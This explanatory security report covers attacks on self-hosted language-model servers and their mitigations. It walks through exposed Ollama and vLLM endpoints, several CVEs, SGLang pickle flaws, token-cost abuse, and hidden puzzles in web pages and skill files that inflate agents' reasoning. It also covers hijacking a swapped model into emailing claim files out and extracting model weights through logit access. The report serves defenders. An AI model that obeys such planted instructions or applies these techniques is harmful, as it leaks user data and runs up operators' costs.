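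A stranger may be able to misuse an application by reaching only its model server. Suppose the insurer's claims assistant runs on an open Ollama server and can read files and send email. A stranger could replace its model with a copy that has an added instruction to email every claim file to an outside address. The next time an employee used the assistant, it might follow that instruction using the insurer's tools and permissions.

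*NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) describes a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA software for running AI agents. In one Windows setup, NemoClaw left the underlying Ollama server reachable from outside. An attacker could rewrite the template that turns each conversation into input for the model, adding hidden instructions to every later conversation. The agent software could not detect these instructions. When an agent uses a self-hosted model, the commands that change models therefore need at least as much protection as the commands that run them.

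### How vLLM's defaults differ

Firms that serve many users at once often choose vLLM, which starts from different settings.

| | Ollama | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Listens by default on | 127.0.0.1 only | Every address of the machine |
| Login | None | Optional key that covers only some paths |
| Can a stranger add or delete models? | Yes | Not by default, though some setups allow changes to the weights |
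| Can a stranger spend money on cloud models? | Yes, if the owner has signed in | No, because vLLM runs only local models |

vLLM has no default host, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, so it accepts connections on all the machine's addresses. On a machine with a public address and no firewall, vLLM is reachable from the internet as soon as it starts. The parts of vLLM that coordinate several GPUs can also listen on every address, and they don't check who connects.

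Setting a key doesn't always protect every path on a server. Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, tested vLLM 0.33.0 with a key set. The server refused a request without the key on its usual chat path but accepted the same request on a second path, provided for compatibility with an Amazon service. This may be more dangerous than having no login at all, because a quick test of the usual path would suggest that the server was secure.

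Hou and colleagues found about 25 times as many Ollama servers as vLLM servers (155,423 against 6,077), even though vLLM has the riskier default listening address. Much of the difference probably arises because Ollama is popular with individuals and small teams, while vLLM is more often run by people who also manage firewalls.

The same study suggests that a login built into the software works better than advice to add one. Ollama servers answered more than 35% of the researchers' requests without a login. Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama, normally requires an account, and its servers answered fewer than 0.1%.

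### Keeping strangers out

The simplest protection is to leave Ollama listening on 127.0.0.1, or to configure vLLM to listen there. If colleagues on other machines need the model, the operator can use a private network address or a VPN, which connects approved computers as if they shared a local network. Strangers on the internet then can't connect directly, but every employee and every infected laptop on the private network can.

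A malicious web page may also reach the model server through DNS rebinding. After an employee opens the page, the attacker points the page's domain name to the server's private address. The browser still treats both as the same website, so code on the page can send commands to the server and read the replies. Ollama checks which website a request comes from, but Cross reports that DNS rebinding defeats this check when the server listens on anything other than 127.0.0.1. A private address is therefore a weak substitute for a login if an agent depends on the model.

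An authenticating proxy, which vLLM's developers recommend, checks a password or key before it forwards a request, and the model server behind it can keep listening on 127.0.0.1. The sample proxy configuration in Ollama's FAQ only forwards requests, so an operator who copies it unchanged exposes the server without a login. The operator has to add the check and should also encrypt the connection, because anyone who intercepts unencrypted traffic can read the password or key along with the prompts. Hou and colleagues found that over 40% of the model services they examined didn't use encryption.

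The proxy should also forward only the paths that users need. Staff who ask questions about claims have no reason to download or delete models, and without this restriction a single leaked key would let a thief do both. With vLLM, the restriction also closes the gaps in the program's own key check, as Chaudary confirmed. The proxy can't protect a port that can still be reached directly, and a thief with a valid key can still run the model.

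Few operators seem to put a login in front of their servers. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at a VPN company found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of various kinds, and that only 2% had a login. The true share with a login is probably higher, because a well-configured proxy shows outsiders only a login page, and a scan may not recognise what is behind it.

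Firewall rules can limit who connects to the server and where the server can connect. For incoming traffic, a rule in the cloud provider's network is safer than one on the machine, because Docker can't bypass it. For outgoing traffic, the operator can allow connections only to the registries that the team uses. An intruder could then no longer fetch a model from an arbitrary address or upload a private one to it, but could still run or delete the models already on the server. Cisco also suggests moving Ollama to an unusual port. That might avoid the simplest scans, but over a quarter of the Ollama servers that Censys found were on ports other than the default.

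Operators can check their own servers by requesting the list of models from an outside connection, such as a phone's mobile network. If a list comes back, even an empty one, the server is open. Getting no reply is less conclusive because the server may still be reachable through an IPv6 address, another port or a forgotten tunnel.

If the server's list of models includes one that nobody on the team installed, Rapid7 advises treating the whole server as compromised. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting it and saving the logs before deleting anything, then replacing every password and key stored on it, revoking its link to any Ollama account and rebuilding it from scratch. A list with no unfamiliar names doesn't rule out an intrusion, because an intruder can also delete models.

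## Software flaws that turn an open endpoint into a compromised server

A stranger who finds the insurer's open Ollama server can run, add or delete models, but only with the commands that Ollama provides. Some software flaws let an attacker take over the machine by making an ordinary request do something the developers never intended. The attacker can then run other programs on it, with access to its files, passwords and network. Other flaws only reveal secrets, which the attacker can then use elsewhere.

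A login keeps strangers from reaching such flaws, as LeakIX points out, but doesn't remove them. On a server without a login, anyone on the internet can try to exploit each new flaw as soon as it becomes known.

### Reading memory beyond the end of a model file

In early 2026, a flaw called Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482) let anyone who could connect to an Ollama server read parts of its memory without a password. Besides the connection, the attacker needed only a computer to receive the stolen data.

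The error was in the code for quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. A model file includes a count of the numbers in each block of weights. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Ollama used this count without checking that the file was long enough. An attacker could upload a small file with a falsely large count and ask Ollama to convert it. Ollama would read past the end of the real data into whatever came next in memory, then save the result as a new model. The attacker could then tell Ollama to upload that model to an outside registry.

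Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program that tries to read past the end of its data. The developers had bypassed this protection for the conversion.

Cyera, a data-security company, tested the attack while three users were chatting with a model. It recovered users' prompts, other models' system prompts and environment variables, which operators often use to pass keys to programs. If a coding agent uses Ollama, the memory can also contain source code and tool output. The flaw didn't let the attacker run programs on the server, but a stolen cloud key or administrator's password might.

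Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw. According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, Ollama now compares the stated size with the file's real size before reading, and the conversion code makes a second check.

Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026, and the fix became public on 25 February. The release notes didn't identify it as a security fix (NewMaxx, 2026, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*). Cyera requested a CVE number on 2 March and received it on 28 April. Its technical article is dated 2 May, and its shorter advisory 5 May. For more than nine weeks after the fix, attackers could study the corrected code while operators had little reason to update quickly.

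CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had recorded no known exploitation as of 4 May, and NewMaxx had found no confirmed victims by 10 May. But the attack doesn't crash the server or produce an error message, so a victim could easily have missed it.

### Where the figure of 300,000 servers came from

Cyera said that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed on the internet, but didn't explain how it had counted them. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) relied on this estimate when it reported that the flaw "likely impacts over 300,000 servers". ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) took the figure from a SecurityWeek article about Cyera's work.

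A search engine may have supplied it. In July 2025, Acherir and Frederic of the security company FuzzingLabs reported in *Vulnerable Ollama instances* that a Shodan search for systems labelled as Ollama returned 270,988 results. They got about 200,000 from two other search engines, one of them run by Censys. Both figures are far above Censys's one-day count and exceed the total that SentinelLABS reached over most of a year.

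Cyera also wrote that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, which GCVE and Ollama's own documentation contradict.

An accurate count of exposed servers would still include some that had installed the patch. Bitsight's *CVE-2026-7482 Details* gives results from an internet scan for this particular flaw. It lists 1,233 observations in the United States, or 32.92% of the total, so the worldwide total is

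1,233 ÷ 0.3292 ≈ 3,750

The page has no date and doesn't explain how Bitsight's scanner recognises the flaw. Still, its total fits the estimate of around 10,000 genuine open servers much better than Cyera's figure does. There are probably a few thousand vulnerable servers on the public internet. Nobody has counted the servers reachable only inside company networks, where malware on a laptop or a dishonest employee could exploit the same flaw.

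### Writing files outside the model folder

An older Ollama flaw, CVE-2024-37032, let an attacker who could reach an open server take over the whole machine by having the server download a model from a registry the attacker ran.

When Ollama downloads a model, the registry sends a fingerprint for each part, a long number calculated from that part's contents. Ollama uses the fingerprint to name the file on disk. It didn't check that the value it received was a fingerprint, so a malicious registry could send a path that led out of the model folder, and Ollama would write the attacker's file there. This error is called path traversal.

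LeakIX explains how an attacker who can write files on a server can also run code on it. The attacker changes a system file that the machine reads whenever a program starts, so that the next program also loads the attacker's code. Ollama starts new processes to run models, so the attacker can trigger this by sending a prompt. A module for Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, carries out all these steps in seconds.

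The flaw was especially dangerous in Docker, where Ollama normally runs as root, the account with unrestricted rights. Root inside a container can often control the host machine if the operator has given the container access to the host's folders or run it in privileged mode, but it doesn't have that control automatically. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34, in May 2024, by accepting only properly formed fingerprints.

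Other developers have since made the same mistake. In May 2026 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that helps researchers and developers handle newly found flaws, described an example in SGLang, an open-source serving program similar to vLLM. An attacker could choose a file name that made SGLang save an upload anywhere it had permission to write.

Ollama's updater for Windows had a related problem, according to NewMaxx. It didn't check the digital signatures of updates, and someone who could forge a reply from the update server could place a program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at each login. No fix had appeared by 10 May 2026, so NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates.

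### Running instructions hidden in a message

Serving programs often divide their work among several processes that send each other data. Many Python programs package this data with a tool called pickle. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the original data, and the receiving program carries them out, so whoever writes the pickle can make that program run almost any command.

In March 2026, CERT/CC published two such flaws in SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, which Igor Stepansky of the cloud-security company Orca Security had found. They did not affect ordinary text-only servers. The attacker needed no login, but the operator had to have switched on one of two optional features, either the one that generates images and other media or the one that divides the processing of inputs among machines.

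With the media feature on, SGLang opened an extra port for messages between its own processes and accepted connections to it on all the machine's addresses. By default, the extra port's number was one higher than the server's normal port, so a login proxy in front of the normal port didn't protect it. SGLang had a setting to limit who could connect, but the code ignored it. A single message to this port could give an attacker all the rights of the SGLang process, including access to the users' prompts, the model's weights and any credentials on the machine.

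Stepansky reported the flaws on 4 February, but SGLang's maintainers answered neither Orca nor CERT/CC. CERT/CC wrote a patch that accepted connections only from the same machine and replaced pickle with msgpack, a format that holds data without instructions. However, the patched program would still try to open a message as a pickle if it wasn't valid msgpack, so most of the protection came from the restriction on connections.

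SGLang fixed both flaws in version 0.5.10 by replacing the ordinary loader with a restricted one, a change zwang86 (2026) proposed in pull request 20904. A maintainer asked how much this would slow the program down, so zwang86 timed each loader over 100,000 runs. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) notes that operators often tune serving options for speed, although the effects on security are less clear.

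Orca had counted more than 20 places where SGLang loaded pickles, so one fix was unlikely to be enough. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another flaw, then unpatched, in a different optional feature. By then SGLang's developers had begun moving to msgpack, but pickle was still on by default.

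The same error has appeared in several companies' software because developers copied one another's code. Oligo Security, which named the pattern ShadowMQ, found that the vulnerable SGLang file began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo's November 2025 account lists four fixes.

| Software | Date of fix | What the developers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
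| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Made each message carry a code calculated with a shared secret |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack |

NVIDIA's change blocks anyone who lacks the shared secret, but an intruder who has it could still send a malicious pickle. Replacing pickle removes that possibility. Oligo also found thousands of exposed ports using ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved in these flaws. Many unrelated programs use ZeroMQ, so most of those ports may have nothing to do with language models.

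### How many servers run old versions

An Ollama server returns its version number to anyone who requests it, so researchers can check that number against lists of vulnerable versions without attacking the server.

LeakIX found that roughly 1,000 of the 12,269 servers in its February 2026 scan, about 8%, were still vulnerable to CVE-2024-37032 some 21 months after the fix.

Acherir and Frederic checked a sample of 1,000 servers in July 2025. They found that 26 had a flaw that could let an attacker run programs, and 74 had one that could crash the server. They estimated the total numbers of affected servers at about 4,000 and 14,800, but these estimates are inconsistent. The second is 7.4% of 200,000 servers, but 2.6% of 200,000 is 5,200. If only 10,000 genuine servers were open, the same percentages would give 260 and 740.

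Malware Patrol, a threat-intelligence company, looked at 4,400 of the 14,000 open servers it had found, probably in mid-2025. Only about 7% ran the latest release of Ollama. New versions come out so often that a server can be out of date within weeks, so this figure is less worrying than the nearly 38% of servers that ran one of four releases from the 0.5 series when version 0.9.0 was already available.

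Decoys may distort all these figures. Their owners can make them report any version, and have a reason to choose an old one if they want to attract attacks.

### Why a model file is untrusted input

A model file can be dangerous to load because, besides the model's numbers, it contains sizes, names and settings that the serving program has to interpret, and anyone can write a file with false ones. Ollama had a flaw of this kind before Bleeding Llama. Malware Patrol lists CVE-2024-39720, a 2024 flaw in which a malformed model file could make the program read beyond its data and crash.

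The harm a malicious file can do depends on the flaw it exploits. With Bleeding Llama, the stolen data was saved to a new file on the victim's disk, so the attacker also needed access to the server to retrieve it. If the flaw lets a file run commands, the attacker only has to publish the file and wait for someone to load it. Many older model files for PyTorch, a popular programming toolkit, are pickles, and loading one from a stranger can run the stranger's code. The newer safetensors format holds no such instructions, but the software that reads it must still be written carefully, since Bleeding Llama involved GGUF, which is also meant to hold only data.

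The files that come with a model need the same caution. *CVE-2026-7669* describes a flaw in how SGLang loads a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. SGLang's tool for replaying recorded crashes also opened pickle files, so an attacker could send an operator a harmful recording and ask for help with it.

However, malicious files are only a small part of the problem. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) analysed 529 flaws in 77 open-source projects for building and running language models. Only 54 (10.2%) came from poor handling of model files, prompt templates, datasets and similar resources.

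A sensible operator downloads models from a known publisher and first opens each one on a separate machine that holds no secrets. Comparing the file's hash with the one the publisher lists can detect tampering in transit, but it can't show that the original was safe.

### What helps when a patch is late

Delaying routine updates by a day or so, which helps against malicious LiteLLM releases, would have done no harm here. An operator who installed every Ollama release a week late would have been safe from Bleeding Llama by early March, two months before Cyera published it, while one who waited for a security warning would have been vulnerable until May. The old program keeps running after an update, so the server stays vulnerable until someone restarts it.

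Until a patch is available, the most useful step is to let only approved machines connect to the server, including its internal ports. Other measures limit what an attacker can do after getting past that restriction.

| Measure | Bleeding Llama | CVE-2024-37032 | SGLang's pickle flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections only to approved registries | The server can't upload stolen memory to the attacker | The server can't reach the malicious registry | The attack still works, but fetching more tools is harder |
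| An ordinary account instead of root | No effect | The attacker can't change system files | The attacker gets only that account's rights |
| No keys or passwords on the machine | Prompts leak, but keys don't | The attacker has fewer ways into other systems | The attacker has fewer ways into other systems |

The second row applies least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights it needs. A model server has to read its weights and use the GPU, but it rarely needs to change system files. Running it in a container without root or access to the host's folders adds protection, though an intruder could still escape through a flaw in the operating system.

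Even if no keys are stored on a cloud machine, an intruder who can run programs on it can request temporary credentials from the metadata service. Even IMDSv2 doesn't prevent this, so the operator has to limit what the machine's cloud role can do. A model server that only needs to download weights can have permission to read one storage folder and nothing else.

These measures don't protect the prompts, which the server must have in memory to answer them. They also don't stop an intruder who controls the serving software from mixing up users' data, as in the attack in *Here is a GIFT*. The insurer could run one server for claims and another for marketing, so a break-in at one wouldn't expose the other's prompts. This is expensive for large models because each server needs its own copy of the weights in GPU memory, so it is probably worthwhile only for the most sensitive work.

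If strangers could reach an Ollama server while it ran a version earlier than 0.17.1, the operator should replace every key the program could have held in memory. NewMaxx also suggests searching proxy and network logs for models uploaded to unfamiliar addresses. An operator who kept no such logs cannot reliably rule out theft, and should treat prompts from that period as possibly leaked.

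## Running up costs through requests the service permits

Someone can cost an operator a lot of money using only requests the service is meant to accept. Serving one more customer costs almost nothing with ordinary software, as Singh (2026) points out in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*, but a model has to compute every answer afresh.

### Why one request costs more than another

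The cost of a request depends mainly on how much text the model reads and writes. Before it answers, a reasoning model works through the problem in reasoning tokens, which providers often hide from the user but bill as output. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, when given factual questions, used an average of 570 reasoning tokens for 70 tokens of answer.

Tools add to the input, because an agent usually resends everything so far each time it calls the model. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls read a total of

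N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

input tokens, according to Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*. With a 2,000-token prompt and 3,000-token results, ten calls read 155,000 tokens and 20 calls read 610,000. At the illustrative price of $5 per million, the input costs 78 cents in the first case and $3.05 in the second. Many providers charge less for text they have just processed, which reduces both figures.

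Each conversation in progress also takes up GPU memory for its KV cache:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes of key-value cache per token at its usual precision. A 4,000-token conversation takes about 1.3 GB, and a 100,000-token one about 33 GB. If a server has 140 GB free after loading the weights, it can hold 106 short conversations at once, or four long ones.

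### Two users under the same limit

Suppose the insurer puts a chatbot on its public website and allows each visitor ten requests a minute. In one day, a policyholder sends 200 short questions about cover, and a programmer sends 200 requests to rewrite long files of code pasted into the chat.

| | Policyholder | Programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per request | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| Output tokens per request, including reasoning | 200 | 8,000 |
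| Cost per request | 1 cent | 50 cents |
| Cost of 200 requests | $2 | $100 |
| Cost of ten requests a minute for 24 hours | $144 | $7,200 |

The same limit applies to both visitors, although one costs 50 times as much as the other. If the chatbot can use tools, the gap may be wider still, because the provider can bill for 20 model calls when the limit counts only one request.

### Free trials

Free trials attract people who want a model's output but never intend to pay for it. Most figures on this abuse come from Stripe, a payments company that sells a tool for blocking it. Stripe links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on its network to multi-account abuse (Bakouch, *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*). Roberts (2026), in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft...*, says that one in six new customers is a token thief. That figure is probably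 too high, because Bakouch's definition of multi-account abuse also covers people who reuse coupons or spread stolen-card payments over several accounts.

Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that the number of abusive trials Stripe detected rose 6.2-fold between November 2025 and February 2026. Some of the rise may come from the growth of Stripe's AI customers, because the figure is a count rather than a share of all trials. Over two months, Stripe blocked more than 550,000 suspicious trials at four AI companies and estimated that this saved them $4.4 million, or about $8 per trial.

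At such small amounts, abuse is profitable only if someone can create accounts in bulk. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) analyses an open-source tool that creates free accounts in bulk for Kiro, Amazon's coding program, which gives access to Claude. The tool imitates the browser details that Amazon checks to detect bots. It then combines the accounts behind one local proxy, so one person can exceed the limit on any single account.

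*How I fight token fraud as a solo founder* (Vo, 2026) describes how ChatPRD, a one-person business that sells an AI tool for product managers, lost tens of thousands of dollars in a year. Fraudsters farmed its free trials, resold its promotional codes and connected their own tool to run its model around the clock. They apparently used some of the tokens to make maps for the games Roblox and Fortnite. Vo eventually ended free trials.

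Ending trials also turns away honest customers, so other companies screen sign-ups instead. One client told Stripe that the share of its trial users who became paying customers rose from one in 25 to one in three after the client blocked fraudulent accounts. If the number of paying customers stayed the same, about 88% of the earlier sign-ups were fraudulent. But Stripe chose this example, and Roberts's article makes clear that it isn't typical of the industry.

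When customers pay at the end of the month, screening at sign-up can miss those who won't pay. Bakouch describes people who use thousands of dollars' worth of computing and then ignore the invoice. Asking for payment in advance prevents this, but honest customers then have to guess how much they will use.

### Public chatbots as free models

A company's support chatbot may be usable without an account. In March 2026, developers noticed that Pepper, the ordering assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would also write Python code. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, one developer worked out how Pepper's web page communicated with its server. Another, Rob Dezendorf, connected that server to the coding tool OpenCode so programmers could use Pepper without visiting Chipotle's site. Dezendorf also published instructions for doing the same with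 other companies' chatbots.

Chipotle quickly changed its service to block the connection. A law professor told Gizmodo that the activity had not meaningfully affected the company's costs, and Dezendorf said the project "started as a joke". *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) provides better evidence of persistent abuse. Lenhard worked on an AI gateway where users first created accounts in bulk for the free credit and then turned to the support chatbot. Lenhard also heard of companies losing millions of dollars a day to abuse, but doesn't name any.

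Instructing a food-ordering chatbot to answer only questions about burritos helps little, because users can often get a model to ignore its instructions. Limiting the length of each message and conversation is more reliable. Few customers need 2,000 tokens to place an order, but a coding tool regularly sends far more.

### Hidden puzzles that prolong reasoning

An attacker can also make other people's requests more expensive. In the OverThink attack, the attacker hides a puzzle in a web page that an application is likely to fetch. When a user asks an ordinary question about the page, the model solves the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers correctly, so the user may notice only a delay.

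Easier puzzles can run up higher costs than harder ones. Across three models, problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens, while Sudoku puzzles took 21,080. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model keeps reasoning when it can check many small steps and go back to correct them. Most of their tests used problems based on Markov decision processes, in which the model calculates the value of a series of choices with partly random outcomes. A program generated variants of these problems, measured how long a model spent on each, and developed new variants from the most effective ones.

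The main experiment inserted one general-purpose puzzle into the text given to nine models. On 100 questions from FreshQA, which the models answered from web articles, o1's reasoning rose 13-fold, from 570 tokens to 7,150. On SQuAD, which has much shorter passages, it rose 46-fold, from 160 to 7,440. The multiple was larger on SQuAD mostly because the starting point was lower, since the puzzle added about 7,000 tokens in both cases. Accuracy didn't fall on either dataset. On FreshQA, reasoning also rose 13-fold for Gemini 2.5, 11-fold for Grok, fivefold for Claude 3.7 and threefold for Mistral's model.

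The total cost rises by a smaller factor than the amount of reasoning, because processing the articles also costs money. At the illustrative prices, an average FreshQA request to o1 would go from 5.2 cents to 21.9 cents, about a fourfold increase, and a SQuAD request from 0.6 cents to 18.9 cents. The experiments didn't measure time, but a model generates tokens one after another, so the delay should grow roughly in line with the number of output tokens.

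The effect persists in newer models. Under attack, GPT-5 used 3,610 reasoning tokens on FreshQA, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini, although both used about 560 without the attack. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

Coding agents are vulnerable too. Kumar and colleagues hid puzzles in code, project descriptions and skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. Poisoned skill files worked best, increasing the amount of reasoning 2.8-fold in Claude Code, 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7-fold in OpenCode running the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. Claude Code and Codex also produced about four times as much other output because they wrote extra programs to solve the puzzles. The requested software still passed all its tests.

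Three commercial and open-source filters for malicious prompts flagged none of the attacks. In a small test, having another model paraphrase the page first cut reasoning to at most 1.5 times the normal amount, but accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%. Paraphrasing every page also costs money.

### Tool results that an agent pays for repeatedly

Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who controls a document service that an agent already uses. The service returns a plausible but heavily padded page, with a note that the results continue on the next page. The agent requests that page, and each later call to the model includes all the padding returned so far.

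The paper reports on 243 sessions across six model families, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Of the 69 attack sessions that could be priced, from a slightly larger set, 51 cost more than 10 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40. No normal session cost more than 2.5 cents. The headline figure, a 14,293-fold amplification, compares a session's total input with the input of its first call, so it is a poor guide to cost.

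Most of the added cost came from making sessions run for more turns. When attacked and normal sessions both ran for four turns, the padding raised costs by at most 31%. The attack can also fail early. All nine sessions that used the simplest version against Llama 3.3 ended within two turns.

Most of these models are old, but the weakness is in the application that resends the text. In a small test with GPT-5.5, 400 tokens of padding in the first tool result reappeared in every later call. A newer model might stop requesting pages sooner, but it would still have to process whatever the application sends.

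Neither *OverThink* nor *Persistent Billable State* describes a real attack of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues say they don't estimate how common such attacks are or why anyone would carry them out. The main obstacle is probably a lack of motive. Poisoning a web page raises the operator's costs but gives the attacker nothing to use or sell, whereas farming free trials yields tokens. A competitor or an extortionist might want to cause the operator a loss, but for now trial abuse deserves more of an operator's attention.

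### Denial of wallet and denial of service

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker makes a customer who is billed by use pay for useless computation. Researchers first formally defined the term for usage-billed cloud programs. If the insurer buys its model from a provider, OverThink puzzles increase its bill while the chatbot keeps working. If the insurer's staff use a flat-price subscription, the provider absorbs the extra cost.

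A self-hoster with a fixed number of GPUs faces denial of service instead, with other users waiting or getting no answer. On the server with 140 GB of free memory, four people with 100,000-token conversations could use nearly all of that memory, leaving little for anyone else. Four employees summarising long reports would have the same effect as four attackers.

A spending cap limits the operator's bill, but an attacker can stop the service by using up the cap. Automatically renting extra machines prevents requests from queuing, but the operator has to pay for the machines.

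### What each limit stops, and whom it inconveniences

An operator can limit each user's tokens, simultaneous requests or total cost. The table applies such limits one at a time to the programmer from the earlier example, who is assumed to shorten requests to fit each limit and keep sending them. The model writes 50 tokens a second.

| Limit per user | Cost of the programmer's 200 requests | Legitimate use that it blocks |
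|---|---|---|
| Ten requests a minute | $100 | Programs that send many short requests |
| 8,000 input tokens per request | $48 | Questions about a long policy or claim file |
| 1,000 output tokens, including reasoning | $65 | Long letters and difficult questions |
| Both token limits | $13 | All the uses in the two rows above |
| One request at a time | $100, spread over nine hours | Agents that work on several parts of a task at once |
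| $3 a day | $3 | A customer with an unusually complicated claim |

The policyholder's $2 of questions would stay within every limit. Allowing one request at a time would reduce the most the programmer's requests could cost in 24 hours from $7,200 to $270, though each request would cost the same. For a self-hoster, it also leaves capacity for other users, provided conversation length is limited too.

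A strict output limit can waste money. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the user gets an incomplete or empty answer, and the operator pays for the tokens anyway. Operators do better to set a lower reasoning level for simple tasks and keep the hard limit well above what those tasks normally need. A cost limit can also be reached partway through an answer, because the operator doesn't know the answer's length in advance. To prevent this, the application can check before each call that the remaining budget covers the longest permitted answer.

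Zhang and colleagues measured how limits affect legitimate agents. A limit of 5 consecutive rounds of tool use interrupted all 60 of their longer test jobs, which needed between 8 and 12 steps. In another test, a budget of 10 cents stopped 9 of 24 jobs, each after it had passed 9 of its 10 milestones. The operator would have paid for most of the work and received no result. With a budget that could rise to 16 cents as a job passed its milestones, 22 of the 24 finished and the budget stopped none early. The higher budget alone may explain the improvement.

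A limit on sudden growth disrupted normal use much less. One version stopped a session if its prompt grew by more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the length of the first prompt. It interrupted only two of 1,050 normal sessions and was usually the first control to detect an attack. An attacker can stay just below the threshold, so the operator still needs a cost limit as well.

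The application can also delete or summarise old tool results instead of resending them in full. Resending them in full cost between 21% and 36% more. After deletion, only two of the 12 tasks that depended on earlier results succeeded on each of two providers. When fixed rules summarised the results, without another model call, ten tasks succeeded on one provider and 11 on the other.

Per-user limits depend on recognising returning users. Someone with 300 free accounts could run up $900 a day in costs under a daily limit of $3 per account. Requiring a payment card or phone number makes extra accounts harder to get, but it puts off people who only want to try the service, and a public support chatbot can't reasonably ask for either. The insurer could give anonymous visitors a small shared daily budget and reserve larger allowances for policyholders who log in. A freeloader could then use up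 the anonymous budget, but logged-in policyholders would still get answers.

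## Copying a model through its answers

Each answer reveals a little about the model that produced it. A paying customer who collects enough answers can try to rebuild the model, which the provider never meant to sell, without breaking into anything.

Researchers call this model extraction. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two possible aims, fidelity and accuracy. An attacker seeking fidelity tries to reproduce the model exactly, including its mistakes, and so needs its weights. An attacker seeking accuracy trains a different model, usually by distillation, to do the same work about as well.

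### Calculating weights from answers

Tramèr and colleagues began this line of research in 2016 with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. One of their targets was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Anyone who sees the probability can reverse the conversion to get a linear equation whose unknowns are the weights and the constant. A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so an attacker can recover it with 21 suitable queries.

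Later researchers recovered small neural networks by making tiny changes to the input and measuring how the output changed. That approach fails on a language model because its input consists of tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. Carlini and colleagues instead started with the model's last layer.

A language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The last layer produces the scores with one multiplication:

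z = W × h

Here z is the list of scores, and h is the hidden vector, a list of d numbers that represents the text so far. W is a matrix with one row of d weights for each token. The vocabulary is much larger than d. In the first Llama models, the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens and d was between 4,096 and 8,192.

Because of this difference in size, an attacker can work out d from the scores. For example, the W of a toy model with three tokens and d = 2 might have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

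| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4) |
| C | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10) |

An outsider who sees only the scores can work out that C's are twice A's plus B's. However many prompts the outsider sends, every new list of scores will be a mixture of A's and B's, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The rank is the largest number of lists of which none is a mixture of the others, and here it is 2, the same as d.

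To attack a real model, the copier puts the scores from n prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Since Q = W × H, where H holds the hidden vectors, the rank of Q can't exceed d. It almost always reaches d once the copier has sent d varied prompts.

Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard calculation, finds the rank. It rewrites Q as U × Σ × Vᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction. In the toy example they are about 13.7, 1.55 and 0, so the rank is 2. On a real model, rounding makes the surplus values tiny rather than zero, so the copier looks for the largest drop from one value to the next. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and came within one of the true size on five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

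The same calculation nearly recovers W itself. The product U × Σ equals W × G, where G is an unknown d × d matrix. The scores alone can't reveal G, since

(W × G) × (G⁻¹ × h) = W × h

The copier learns W only up to a linear transformation. For example, if someone doubled every number in W and halved every hidden vector, the scores would stay the same, so the copier could not detect the change.

### What the attack cost and what stayed secret

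No commercial provider returned all the scores, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 chosen tokens. The researchers could raise four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and so recover four scores per request.

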